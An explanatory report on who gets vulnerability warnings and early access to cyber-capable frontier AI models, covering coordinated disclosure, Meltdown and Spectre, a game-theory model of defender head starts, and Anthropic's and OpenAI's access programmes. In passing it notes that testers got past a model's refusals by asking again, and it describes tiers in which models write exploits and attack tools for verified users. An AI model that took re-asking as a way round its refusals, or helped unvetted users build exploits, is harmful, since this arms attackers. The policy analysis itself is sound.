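# Who receives warnings, access and evaluation first when a frontier AI model is released

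## What does the order of warnings, access and evaluation mean?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In 2026 the strongest can find flaws in software, write working attacks that exploit them and combine several steps of a break-in. A company that has built such a model can give it to some groups before others, and often does. Its own staff have it first. A government laboratory, a handful of testers or some firms with a lot of software to protect may get it next. Paying customers and the public get it later, if at all. The order matters because the same model helps both people who repair systems and people who attack them.

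"Order" can mean four things here, and people who argue about one often have another in mind. The order of warning is who learns, and when, that a flaw exists or that a model with a certain ability is coming. The order of access is who may run the model. The order of evaluation is who may test it, how early, and with or without its safeguards. The order of authority is who may certify a model as fit for release or block it. An organization can have a place in one order but not in another. For example, a software maker can receive a report of a flaw that a model found without ever using the model, and a government laboratory can test a model for weeks without having the power to stop its release.

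The developer always has the first chance to find out what its model can do. The next to receive warnings or access are usually the government of its own country, the makers of software in which the model has found flaws, companies the developer selects as early users, and outside evaluators, which test a model or its safeguards. Other governments, independent researchers and the public tend to wait longest. Some recipients are both government bodies and evaluators, such as CAISI, in the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

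Developers space out access in two main ways. In a staged release, they give the model to successive groups of users. In a trusted access programme, they give vetted users the model before everyone else, or a less restricted version than others get.

### One flaw, from discovery to installed patch

Most of the vocabulary comes from software security. Suppose a researcher notices that a video player crashes when it opens a certain malformed file. If an attacker could use the crash to take control of the machine, the flaw is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that someone can use to break the software's security. An exploit is a working method or program for doing that. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before a fix exists.

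The researcher reports the flaw to the company behind the player. Engineers there confirm it, judge how serious it is, and write and test a patch, which is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. When they publish the patch, most users are still exposed because they have not installed it. The time between publication and installation is the patch gap. The gap can include an extra step when the flaw is in a component such as a chip's driver software, because the component's maker sends its patch to another company, which must then build it into its own product. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, Google's team that looks for software flaws, pointed out that the flaw is not fixed for users until the update is on their device.

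Publishing the patch also informs attackers. Anyone with the skill can compare the new version of the program with the old one and work out the flaw from what changed. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) compares the steps each side must take. The attacker has to discover a flaw, weaponise it and strike, while the defender has to discover it, build, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The defender's route is longer, so the attacker tends to finish first unless defenders get a head start, a period in which they have a warning or a model that attackers lack.

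### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day deadline

In the software industry, coordinated vulnerability disclosure gives a head start to those who can fix a flaw. They learn of it first, and the public learns of it after a fix or a deadline. The early recipients often agree to an embargo, which means keeping the flaw secret until a set date.

In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018) told a US Senate committee who should receive early warning of a flaw, and in what order. He managed vulnerability analysis at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon University team with about thirty years' experience of such cases. The companies that made the faulty component come first, followed by companies that build it into their own products. In rare cases, the group also includes large service providers, operators of critical infrastructure and national response teams. A company's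 priority depends on its ability to fix the flaw, not its size or how much it stands to lose. Manion considered coordination between one researcher and one company a largely solved problem. Coordination among many companies remained unsolved, because a larger group makes a leak more likely and so calls for a shorter embargo, while the slowest member needs a longer one.

Before Google set up Project Zero in 2014, its researchers had for over a decade let software makers decide when a flaw was made public. The results were disappointing. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Evidence was also growing that attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws, in which case delaying publication protects nobody. So the team set a deadline that the software maker does not control. Under the July 2025 rules, the maker has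 90 days to release a patch. If it does, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch; if not, it publishes them at the deadline. A maker that is nearly ready can get 14 extra days. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the limit is seven days instead of 90.

By Project Zero's own count, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days between February 2015 and July 2025, and another 238 within the extra two weeks. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* described many teams, including Facebook's, modelling their policies on Project Zero's, and Landolt and colleagues treat 90 days as the industry norm.

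Publishing an unfixed flaw could put users in danger, but Project Zero argues that its reports usually describe one step in a longer attack, and that anyone able to build the rest could probably have found another way in. That argument holds as long as turning a bug report into a reliable exploit takes scarce skill and a lot of work.

The team also doesn't, by default, share its reports with third parties who would only be affected by the flaw. It has seen this kind of sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about who receives the reports. In July 2025 it began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which product has the flaw but not what the flaw is. Companies further down the supply chain then at least know that a patch is coming.

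### Meltdown and Spectre

The disclosure of Meltdown and Spectre in January 2018 showed what can go wrong with a list of recipients. Both are flaws in processors. A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions come next and starting on them early. This leaves traces in its fast memory, from which an attacker can infer protected data such as passwords and encryption keys. Customers who share a cloud provider's machines were particularly at risk. Chips from Intel, AMD and Arm were all vulnerable to some degree, and repairs generally required changes to both the chips' internal code and operating systems, so competitors had to cooperate in secret.

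Project Zero reported the flaws in June 2017 and, after consulting the companies, set publication for 9 January 2018. Rumours spread before then, and the flaws became public on 3 January. Google records the wait as 216 days in its list of exceptions to its deadline.

The companies later had to explain whom they had told about the flaws. Intel (2018) answered questions from a House committee, and Kim (2018), in *Testimony of Joyce Kim*, testified for Arm in the Senate. Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government* (a Wall Street Journal report) and CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* identified Chinese companies among those told. Edge (2018), in *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities*, reported on a panel where free-software developers described when they had learned of the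 flaws.

| When | Who learned of the flaws | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm (Arm on 1 June) | Manion; Kim |
| Within ten days of 1 June | Arm's "architecture partners", which design their own chips around Arm's architecture | Kim |
| Before publication, exact dates undisclosed | Microsoft, Amazon, Lenovo, Alibaba, Huawei | Fox Business; CyberScoop |
| Around late October 2017 | Maintainers of the Linux kernel | Edge |
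| Late December 2017 | Developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system | Edge |
| 3 January 2018, with the public | The Department of Homeland Security and its response team US-CERT; CERT/CC; many smaller cloud companies | Intel; Fox Business |
| January 2018 | Arm's "implementation partners", which use its finished designs | Kim |

Chinese companies therefore knew before the US government did, with one possible exception. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* quotes Senator John Thune as saying that only IBM had reported contacting the government before 3 January. A former National Security Agency employee told the Journal it was a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew too, because it monitors such communications. Alibaba said the idea that it had shared anything with the Chinese authorities was speculative and baseless, and the researchers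 who raised the concern had no evidence of misuse.

Nobody seems to have decided to exclude the US government. According to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*, Google left it to the chip companies to inform governments, as it usually does. Intel wrote that it had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January, but that the leak came first. It also defended telling so few people, arguing that telling more would not have produced fixes sooner and would have made an early leak more likely.

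The companies left out objected to the head start that others had been given. Bryan Cantrill of Joyent, a cloud provider, said that others had had six months to prepare while his own staff were "scrambling". DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January. Data Center Dynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre* reported that several smaller providers set up a shared chat channel to pool what little the chip makers had told them. Microsoft, Google and Amazon, by contrast, could soon announce that their cloud customers were largely protected. One panellist in Edge's account spoke of an "exclusive club" with no visible rules of entry, and the moderator, Jonathan Corbet, worried that membership was becoming a commercial advantage. Volunteer projects were in an even worse position because they were not customers of the chip makers. Slashdot's *OpenBSD's De Raadt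 Pans 'Incredibly Bad' Disclsoure of Intel CPU Bug* quoted Theo de Raadt, who leads the OpenBSD operating system, calling the practice "selective disclosure".

Kees Cook, a Google engineer on the panel, thought the secrecy was worth it despite the problems with the notifications, because if the news had broken in July 2017, there would have been months without any fix. Another panellist, the hardware designer Andrew Huang, suspected that state-level attackers had learned of the flaws at the same time as the first recipients, and that the embargo therefore mostly kept the information from people who could have helped. He offered no evidence for this, and it is hard to see what evidence there could be.

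On the narrower question of whether US-CERT should have known, I think Manion's testimony establishes that the risk of a leak was small.

In tens of thousands of cases, he knew of no premature disclosure by US-CERT or its sister teams, and of only a few by organisations that CERT/CC had notified. The actual leak came instead from observers who noticed Linux developers accepting changes that slowed the system down. The developers would normally have refused such changes, so the observers worked out that there was a serious reason for them.

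It is harder to say which other governments deserved a warning. Governments are customers and regulators as well as defenders, and a company that warns one has to explain to the others why it didn't warn them. Short notice can also come after a leak. A Microsoft programme gives qualified governments five days' warning of a disclosure, which would have been too late for Meltdown and Spectre because they leaked six days early.

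Manion thought the process was reasonably successful overall but put too much emphasis on preventing leaks, which disadvantaged people who defend critical infrastructure. Arm adjusted its practice within months. When another variant emerged in 2018, Arm briefed the Department of Homeland Security before publication and gave affected implementation partners about a month's notice.

### From flaws to models

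AI developers adopted staggered release before their models were much use to hackers. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smaller versions. Later proposals for "structured access" called for users to reach a model through a channel the developer controls instead of downloading it. Landolt and colleagues count both among the forerunners of giving defenders early access to a model.

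*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) applies the disclosure process for software flaws to AI. It proposes that anyone who finds a dangerous ability in a model report it to a coordinator in the US government, who passes the important reports to the agencies and companies able to prepare a defence before the public hears. In one example, a model turns out before release to be good at cyberattack, and the government and the developer use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. The analogy with software is imperfect because a software maker can remove a flaw, but nobody can patch the whole world's software against an ability. Many experts interviewed for the paper also complained that nobody had defined the dangerous abilities precisely enough to report them.

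Warnings about Meltdown covered a few related flaws and went to companies that could act on them. A frontier model can find flaws in any software its user points it at, including software whose makers have never heard of the early-access programme. Anyone with early access can therefore produce both warnings and exploits, and decide whom to tell. Early access is itself an advance warning, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its model Claude Mythos Preview first, treats it as one. Landolt and colleagues cite Mozilla, which used that model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

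The old arrangement also depended on attackers being slow. Keeping a flaw secret for ninety days helps only if nobody else finds it in that time, and the patch gap is tolerable only if it takes a while to work out an exploit from a patch. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI is eroding both conditions because agents can rediscover the same flaw with little effort, and the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit has shrunk from days or weeks to hours. These changes would also weaken Project Zero's case for publishing unfixed flaws, which assumes that exploits take substantial resources to build.

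In one respect, a developer that runs a model on its own computers has more control than Intel had. It can watch how people use the model and cut off those who abuse it, whereas Intel could not make a company forget a secret. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the developer loses that control on the day of release.

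## Why does it matter who gets a model first?

Repairing software usually takes more steps than attacking it, so giving both sides the same better tool may not help them equally. Economists studied a related timing problem, how long to keep a single flaw secret, long before anyone applied it to AI models.

### The best deadline for a single flaw

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models disclosure as a game between two parties. A coordinator, such as CERT/CC, knows of a flaw and decides how long to keep it from the public. The software maker then decides when to release a patch. The coordinator can't write the patch itself and controls only the length of this "protected period", which affects how soon the patch comes and how good it is.

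If the coordinator published every flaw immediately, attackers would learn of it before users had a fix to install. But if it never published, the maker would have little reason to hurry the fix, because it pays for the engineers while its customers suffer much of the damage from an attack.

The best deadline therefore lies in between. Each extra day gives the maker more time to fix the flaw before attackers hear of it, but it also reduces the pressure on the maker and gives attackers another day to find the flaw themselves. The coordinator should stop extending the deadline once another day would do more harm than good.

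Whether publishing a flaw helps depends on how easily attackers can find flaws on their own. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) models a software maker, its users and a hacker, and assumes that every update reveals the flaw it repairs. In the model, disclosure can be the best policy only if searching for a zero-day is easy for the hacker. If searching is hard, an update gives the hacker a flaw they might never have found, and users who don't install the update are worse off. If searching is easy, the hacker will attack anyway, and the update at least protects the people who install it.

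Landolt and colleagues start from Canann's result. As AI makes software vulnerabilities easier to find, the timing of disclosure protects fewer people, but a developer can still control when attackers get the more capable model.

### The game in *The Oracle's Gambit*

The game has three players: a developer, a defender and an attacker. It lasts 48 one-week rounds. The developer moves first and chooses a window, the number of rounds it will keep its new model from the attacker. If the window is zero, both sides get the model immediately. If it is longer, the defender gets the model immediately and the attacker keeps using the previous generation until the window closes. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides for the whole game.

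The defender and the attacker then race over one to three flaws, with each player taking one action per round. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then use the exploit in every remaining round. Once the patch has shipped, the attacker can also work backwards from it to an exploit without having found the flaw first. Shipping always succeeds. For every other step towards a patch or an exploit, the probability that an attempt succeeds depends on the player's AI model. A failed attempt uses up a round and changes nothing else.

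An attack does one unit of damage while no user has the patch. After the patch ships, the damage falls as users install it:

damage per attack = 1 − min(1, 0.11 × rounds since the patch shipped)

The figure of 0.11 comes from an industry estimate that software companies take about 63 days, or nine rounds, to fix a known flaw on their systems. In the game, better AI doesn't speed this up.

The developer's payoff is the defender's result minus a penalty for each round in which the developer withholds the model from the attacker. The penalty represents the cost of delaying a product, and Landolt and colleagues set it at 0.05 units of damage per round. For every possible window, they work backwards from the last round to find the best play for both sides in every possible situation. They then pick the window with the highest payoff for the developer.

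### A simplified race

The following example and its numbers are invented for this report. A step that succeeds with probability *p* in each round takes 1/*p* rounds on average. The defender has three such steps (find the flaw, write the patch, test it) and then needs one round to release the patch. The attacker has two (find the flaw, build the exploit). The example assumes for now that the attacker can't work backwards from the patch.

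If *p* is 0.2 for both sides, the defender needs 3 × 5 + 1 = 16 rounds on average and the attacker needs 2 × 5 = 10. If a new model raises *p* to 0.4 for both, the defender needs 8.5 rounds and the attacker needs 5, so the attacker still finishes first. If only the defender has the new model, the patch ships after 8.5 rounds on average and the exploit is ready after 10.

| Success rate per round | Patch ships | Exploit ready | Chance that the exploit comes first | Exposure, 9 rounds to install | Exposure, 3 rounds to install |
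|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for both | 16 | 10 | 73% | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 for both | 8.5 | 5 | 78% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 for the defender, 0.2 for the attacker | 8.5 | 10 | 43% | 3.1 | 0.4 |

"Exposure" is the time during which the attacker has a working exploit, weighted by the share of users who still lack the patch. In the first row, every user is unprotected for the first six of these rounds. The unprotected share then falls steadily to zero over nine rounds, which counts as another 4.5 rounds.

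Giving both sides the better model cuts exposure from 10.5 rounds to 8, so it helps the defender somewhat. But it also makes the attacker slightly more likely to finish first, because shipping still takes one round. Giving the model only to the defender cuts exposure to about 3 rounds.

Luck matters more than the averages show. In the third row, the defender is faster on average, but the attacker still finishes first in 43% of races. The averages also understate exposure, especially in that row, because a bad loss adds more exposure than an easy win removes. The head start is therefore worth somewhat less than the table suggests, though still a lot.

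Installation time matters even if the defender wins. If installation takes nine rounds, only a sixth of users have the patch when the exploit arrives. If it takes three rounds, half have it by then and the rest get it soon after.

The defender can still lose the race if its head start is too short. Suppose the attacker gets the new model after *W* rounds, where *W* is at most 10. Using average times, the exploit is then ready after about 5 + *W*/2 rounds. With a four-round head start, the attacker has an exploit after seven rounds, before the patch ships. The defender needs a head start of seven rounds to draw level. Still, a four-round head start cuts exposure from 8 rounds to 6, so even one too short to win the race can reduce the damage.

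### Results with estimated success rates

Nobody has measured how likely a given AI model is to write a working patch in a given week. Landolt and colleagues asked a panel of five GPT-5.1 instances to estimate it, each playing a different security expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each instance estimated the success rates of five models from the same benchmark results and developers' documents. The table shows the panel's average estimates, and the last two columns are calculated from them as in the example above.

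| Model | Find flaw | Build exploit | Exploit from patch | Write patch | Test patch | Average rounds to ship a patch | Average rounds to an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 35 | 39 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 21 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 15 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 13 | 12 |
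| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 10 | 7 |

On these numbers, the attacker's lead with the newest model comes partly from having fewer steps, which is the paper's explanation, and partly from AI improving faster at attack than at defense, which the paper's explanation leaves out. With the two oldest models, the defender is slightly ahead on average despite having more steps, because those models were so bad at building exploits. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the estimated rate for building exploits rises more than sixfold, while the rates for writing and testing patches roughly triple.

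In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's result barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22, where one unit is roughly one attack on a completely unpatched population. Landolt and colleagues call this a "Red Queen's race", after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the defender's result improves to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26. They conclude that the gap in capability between the two sides matters more than the level of capability they share.

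With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 rounds, or 168 days. It improves the defender's result by 3.48 compared with immediate public release, while the delay lowers the developer's result by 1.2. With one flaw, the best window is about half as long. It presumably grows with the number of flaws because the defender can work on only one at a time. Mozilla had 271 flaws to fix in Firefox, but the calculation becomes too large to run beyond three, so we can't use the game to estimate how long a window a real software maker would need.

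Landolt and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the panel's estimates by repeating the one-flaw calculation 150 times for each of the four steps from one model to the next. Each time, they drew random success rates around the panel's averages, with a wider spread where its members had disagreed more. Early release to defenders was the developer's best choice in 80% of draws for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and in 95% for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The percentages for the other two steps fell in between.

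### What the result depends on

The 80–95% is how often the answer stays the same when the success rates change and everything else in the game stays fixed. It is not the probability that early release is the right policy. Every draw has one defender, who has the model, and one attacker, who doesn't.

Under those conditions, early access can't hurt the defender, who can always decline to use the better tool. The remaining question is whether the defender's gain outweighs the developer's loss from delaying release, and there are no public data on that loss. Landolt and colleagues set it at 0.05 because the choice about early access isn't trivial in that range. For Mythos Preview they also tried other values. Some period of early access was optimal throughout the range they examined, but the best period got shorter as the loss from delay grew.

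The success rates are the weakest part of the evidence. The panel used GPT-5.1, so no model was judging itself. But one model playing all five roles is likely to repeat the same mistakes, so the disagreement between roles probably understates the uncertainty. At least one estimate also looks too low. The paper's introduction says the time from patch to exploit has shrunk to hours, yet at a rate of 0.29 per weekly round, an attacker with Mythos Preview needs more than three weeks on average. Some of this gap comes from the game's limit of one attempt a week. Real attackers and defenders could run many attempts in parallel.

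The game also lets the defender see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw. A real defender with a hundred open reports doesn't know which flaw someone is about to exploit, and will sometimes fix the wrong one first. Landolt and colleagues accept that this visibility makes their defender too strong, but argue that it doesn't change which release policy is best, since the protection comes from the difference in capability. That seems plausible for the direction of the result, but it is less reassuring about the size, because a head start helps a defender more when they know which flaws to fix first.

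Assuming a single defender is a bigger simplification, because real programmes give a model to some defenders and not to others, and those left out have only older tools against the same attackers. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found measurable gains for the firms in Project Glasswing but also a gap in software security between firms in different countries.

Finally, the developer in the game counts all harm to the defender as its own loss. A real company probably gives more weight to its own revenue, and Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that it may then choose a shorter window than is best for society. In Arora and his co-authors' model, the software maker has a similar incentive to patch too late, but a coordinator corrects for this by setting the deadline. *The Oracle's Gambit* has no coordinator, and the developer sets its own window.

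### When a head start fails

A head start only helps defenders who can fix the flaws they find. When Landolt and colleagues varied each success rate in turn, the rates for testing and writing patches had the largest effect on both the attacker's success and the defender's result. Finding flaws faster doesn't help much if engineers have no time to write and test the repairs. This supports Manion's rule for software flaws, which gives priority to those able to make the fix. Early access therefore has to come with enough staff or automation to deal with what the model finds.

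Beyond that, the attacker has to stay behind for long enough, and there are several ways for that to go wrong.

#### Leaks

The game assumes that no attacker gets the model before the window closes. But a thief could copy the model's parameters, which would end the head start permanently. Someone could also take over an early user's account, which would suspend the head start until the developer noticed and cut off access. A list of unpatched flaws could leak even if the model didn't. An undetected leak of the model may be worse than a public release, because the attacker would have it while most defenders were still waiting.

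The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients and with time. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking in any week. Over 24 weeks, ten recipients would have a 21% chance of at least one leak, and fifty recipients a 70% chance. So a developer that wants to protect more of the world's software by admitting more defenders must usually accept a shorter window. Manion described the same conflict for embargoes on processor flaws.

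#### Independent rediscovery

An attacker doesn't need the newest model to find a particular flaw, because an older model or a rival developer's may find it with enough attempts. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai had published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. This shows that a company outside the American access programmes was searching some of the world's most widely used code on a large scale, though not how many of the flaws an American model had already found.

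By Z.ai's figures, its model GLM-5.3 is also about as good as the best American models at finding flaws. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. CyberGym tests whether a model can find flaws that are already known, which may be easier than finding new ones. GLM-5.3 was well behind at building exploits, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5. If those figures hold up, a head start now gives defenders very little time in which only they can find a flaw, and somewhat more before others can build an exploit for it.

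#### Open-weight models that catch up

Early access to a model stops being an advantage once anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but those partners keep their head start only until Z.ai publishes the model's parameters.

The most recent estimate of the lag, from October 2026, is by Lee and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, they found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on their index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI built the index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can construct exploits.

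In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works, Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released a little under seven months before it. UK AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer such networks to test on. The difference between the July and October estimates doesn't mean the lag has grown, because the two groups tested different models in different ways.

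These figures may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and estimated that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and UK AISI then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks.

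UK AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to maximise their performance. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again. An attempt at the simulated networks cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

The lag before open-weight models catch up limits how long a window can be useful. Landolt and colleagues' window of 168 days, about five and a half months, is within UK AISI's range for the lag and slightly shorter than Lee and Barry's. The attacker in Landolt's analysis stays a generation behind for as long as the developer likes, but a real attacker can switch to an open-weight model once a good enough one appears. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, so with a lag of six to seven months, an open-weight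 equivalent would arrive in October or November. It may well take longer, because Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had measured. The institute cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

Uren (2026), in the security newsletter *Seriously Risky Business*, concluded that progress in open-weight models makes the debate about restricting Mythos moot. That is right if the aim is to keep such abilities from attackers permanently, but less convincing if the aim is to give defenders a temporary head start. Six months is enough time to find and repair many flaws, provided that defenders start at once and the developer doesn't count on having a year.

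#### Exploits built from the patch

Even defenders who ship a patch first give attackers something to work from. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with Firefox, whose security fixes can be public before the update containing them reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Closed models can do this too, as Anthropic found when it gave Mythos Preview recent patches for Firefox and Windows.

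If the attacker in the simplified race can produce an exploit as soon as the patch ships, exposure can't fall below 4.5 rounds when installation takes nine rounds, or below 1.5 when it takes three, however early the defender finishes. Giving defenders more capable models doesn't lower either minimum. In the full game, attackers almost entirely stop turning patches into exploits once all users have a patch within about 16 days of its release, compared with the 63 days the game treats as normal. The real threshold is probably shorter, because this result relies on the panel's estimate that attackers turn patches into exploits slowly.

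## Which defenders have been given models first, and who chose them?

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each set up a programme to give defenders a head start. Anthropic began by picking the defenders itself, while OpenAI invited people to apply and checked who they were. By the autumn, each company had adopted much of the other's method.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic itself, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. All twelve are American, and JPMorganChase is the only bank. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

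Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. They could scan both their own code and open-source code. Anthropic expected the launch partners to look for flaws in their own systems, examine compiled programs without the source code, secure devices such as laptops and servers, and run penetration tests (authorised simulated attacks).

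It offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Open-source security groups received another $4 million in cash: $2.5 million for the Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF projects, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. The credits pay mostly for finding flaws and writing patches with Mythos, whereas the cash can pay people to review and ship the repairs. Landolt and colleagues' results suggest that the capacity to repair flaws is scarcer than the capacity to find them.

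On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new organisations were based in more than 15 countries, and many worked in fields the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code a lot of other organisations rely on.

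### How Anthropic chose the members

Anthropic said its main criterion for the June group was that a successful attack on a member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

This differs from Manion's rule, which puts those able to make the fix first. The same organisations often qualify under both rules, because a vendor with hundreds of millions of users can usually repair its own product. The results differ for an organisation that mainly runs software it has bought. A water company, for instance, could use Mythos to find a flaw in its control system and then have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it.

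The security requirements make sense because the risk of a leak grows quickly with membership. At the invented leak rate used earlier, the chance of at least one leak within 24 weeks is 70% with 50 recipients and 99% with 200.

Neither announcement names the 40 or the 150, specifies the security requirements, or explains how Anthropic arrived at the figure of 100 million people. Anthropic consulted the US government before the June expansion, but it did not say whether officials proposed or vetoed members. It also did not say who had asked to join and been refused. Some members, including the British security company Sophos, announced their own membership.

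The April announcement gave open-source maintainers a way to apply, through a separate programme called Claude for Open Source, but gave companies none. Organisations instead spent two months pressing Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), which described security vendors, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure as "scrambling" to get frontier models.

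### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, two months before Glasswing. It reasoned that many models with cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, so its own models should strengthen defenders from the start. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that individuals verify their identity online to get access, while companies request it for a team. Willison (2026) noted in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that the identity check uses a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes.

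On 14 April, a week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI announced that it would expand its own trusted-access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled software without its source code. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

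At the end of April, OpenAI opened the programme to American federal, state and local government offices that passed its checks. Gold reported for CNN, in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, that OpenAI had also held a workshop in Washington where the Pentagon, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security tried its latest model.

By May, there were three levels of access to the next model, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with examples. In the first, a user asks for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw, to check that a repair works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks which software version is installed. For a verified defender, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. When the user then asks to run the exploit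 against a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses even for verified defenders, but the third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, builds a tool to do it. OpenAI reserved that level for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing and offered it first to defenders of critical infrastructure.

OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model for its highest access tier, to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. The main difference was that it refused fewer requests. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing. OpenAI also warned that customers who wanted it to keep no record of their use might not get these models.

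### The dispute over who should decide

OpenAI presented its April expansion as an alternative to the kind of selection Anthropic had made. It did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria, such as proof of identity, that software could increasingly apply without case-by-case human judgement. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that the company shouldn't be the sole judge of who gets its tools, and that defensive AI shouldn't be reserved for "the Fortune 50".

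Another argument was that if attackers will soon have similar tools, legitimate defenders lose time to prepare while they wait for approval. In an action plan published that month, OpenAI predicted that advanced cyber abilities would not stay confined to a few American laboratories for long.

Anthropic answered that a wide release would also equip attackers. AFP reported that the company had set its strict limits to give defenders time to make repairs first. In June, Anthropic added that a general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. It said it had not yet built such safeguards and, as far as it knew, neither had any other developer.

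Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that the head start would be short but disagreed about how to use it. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

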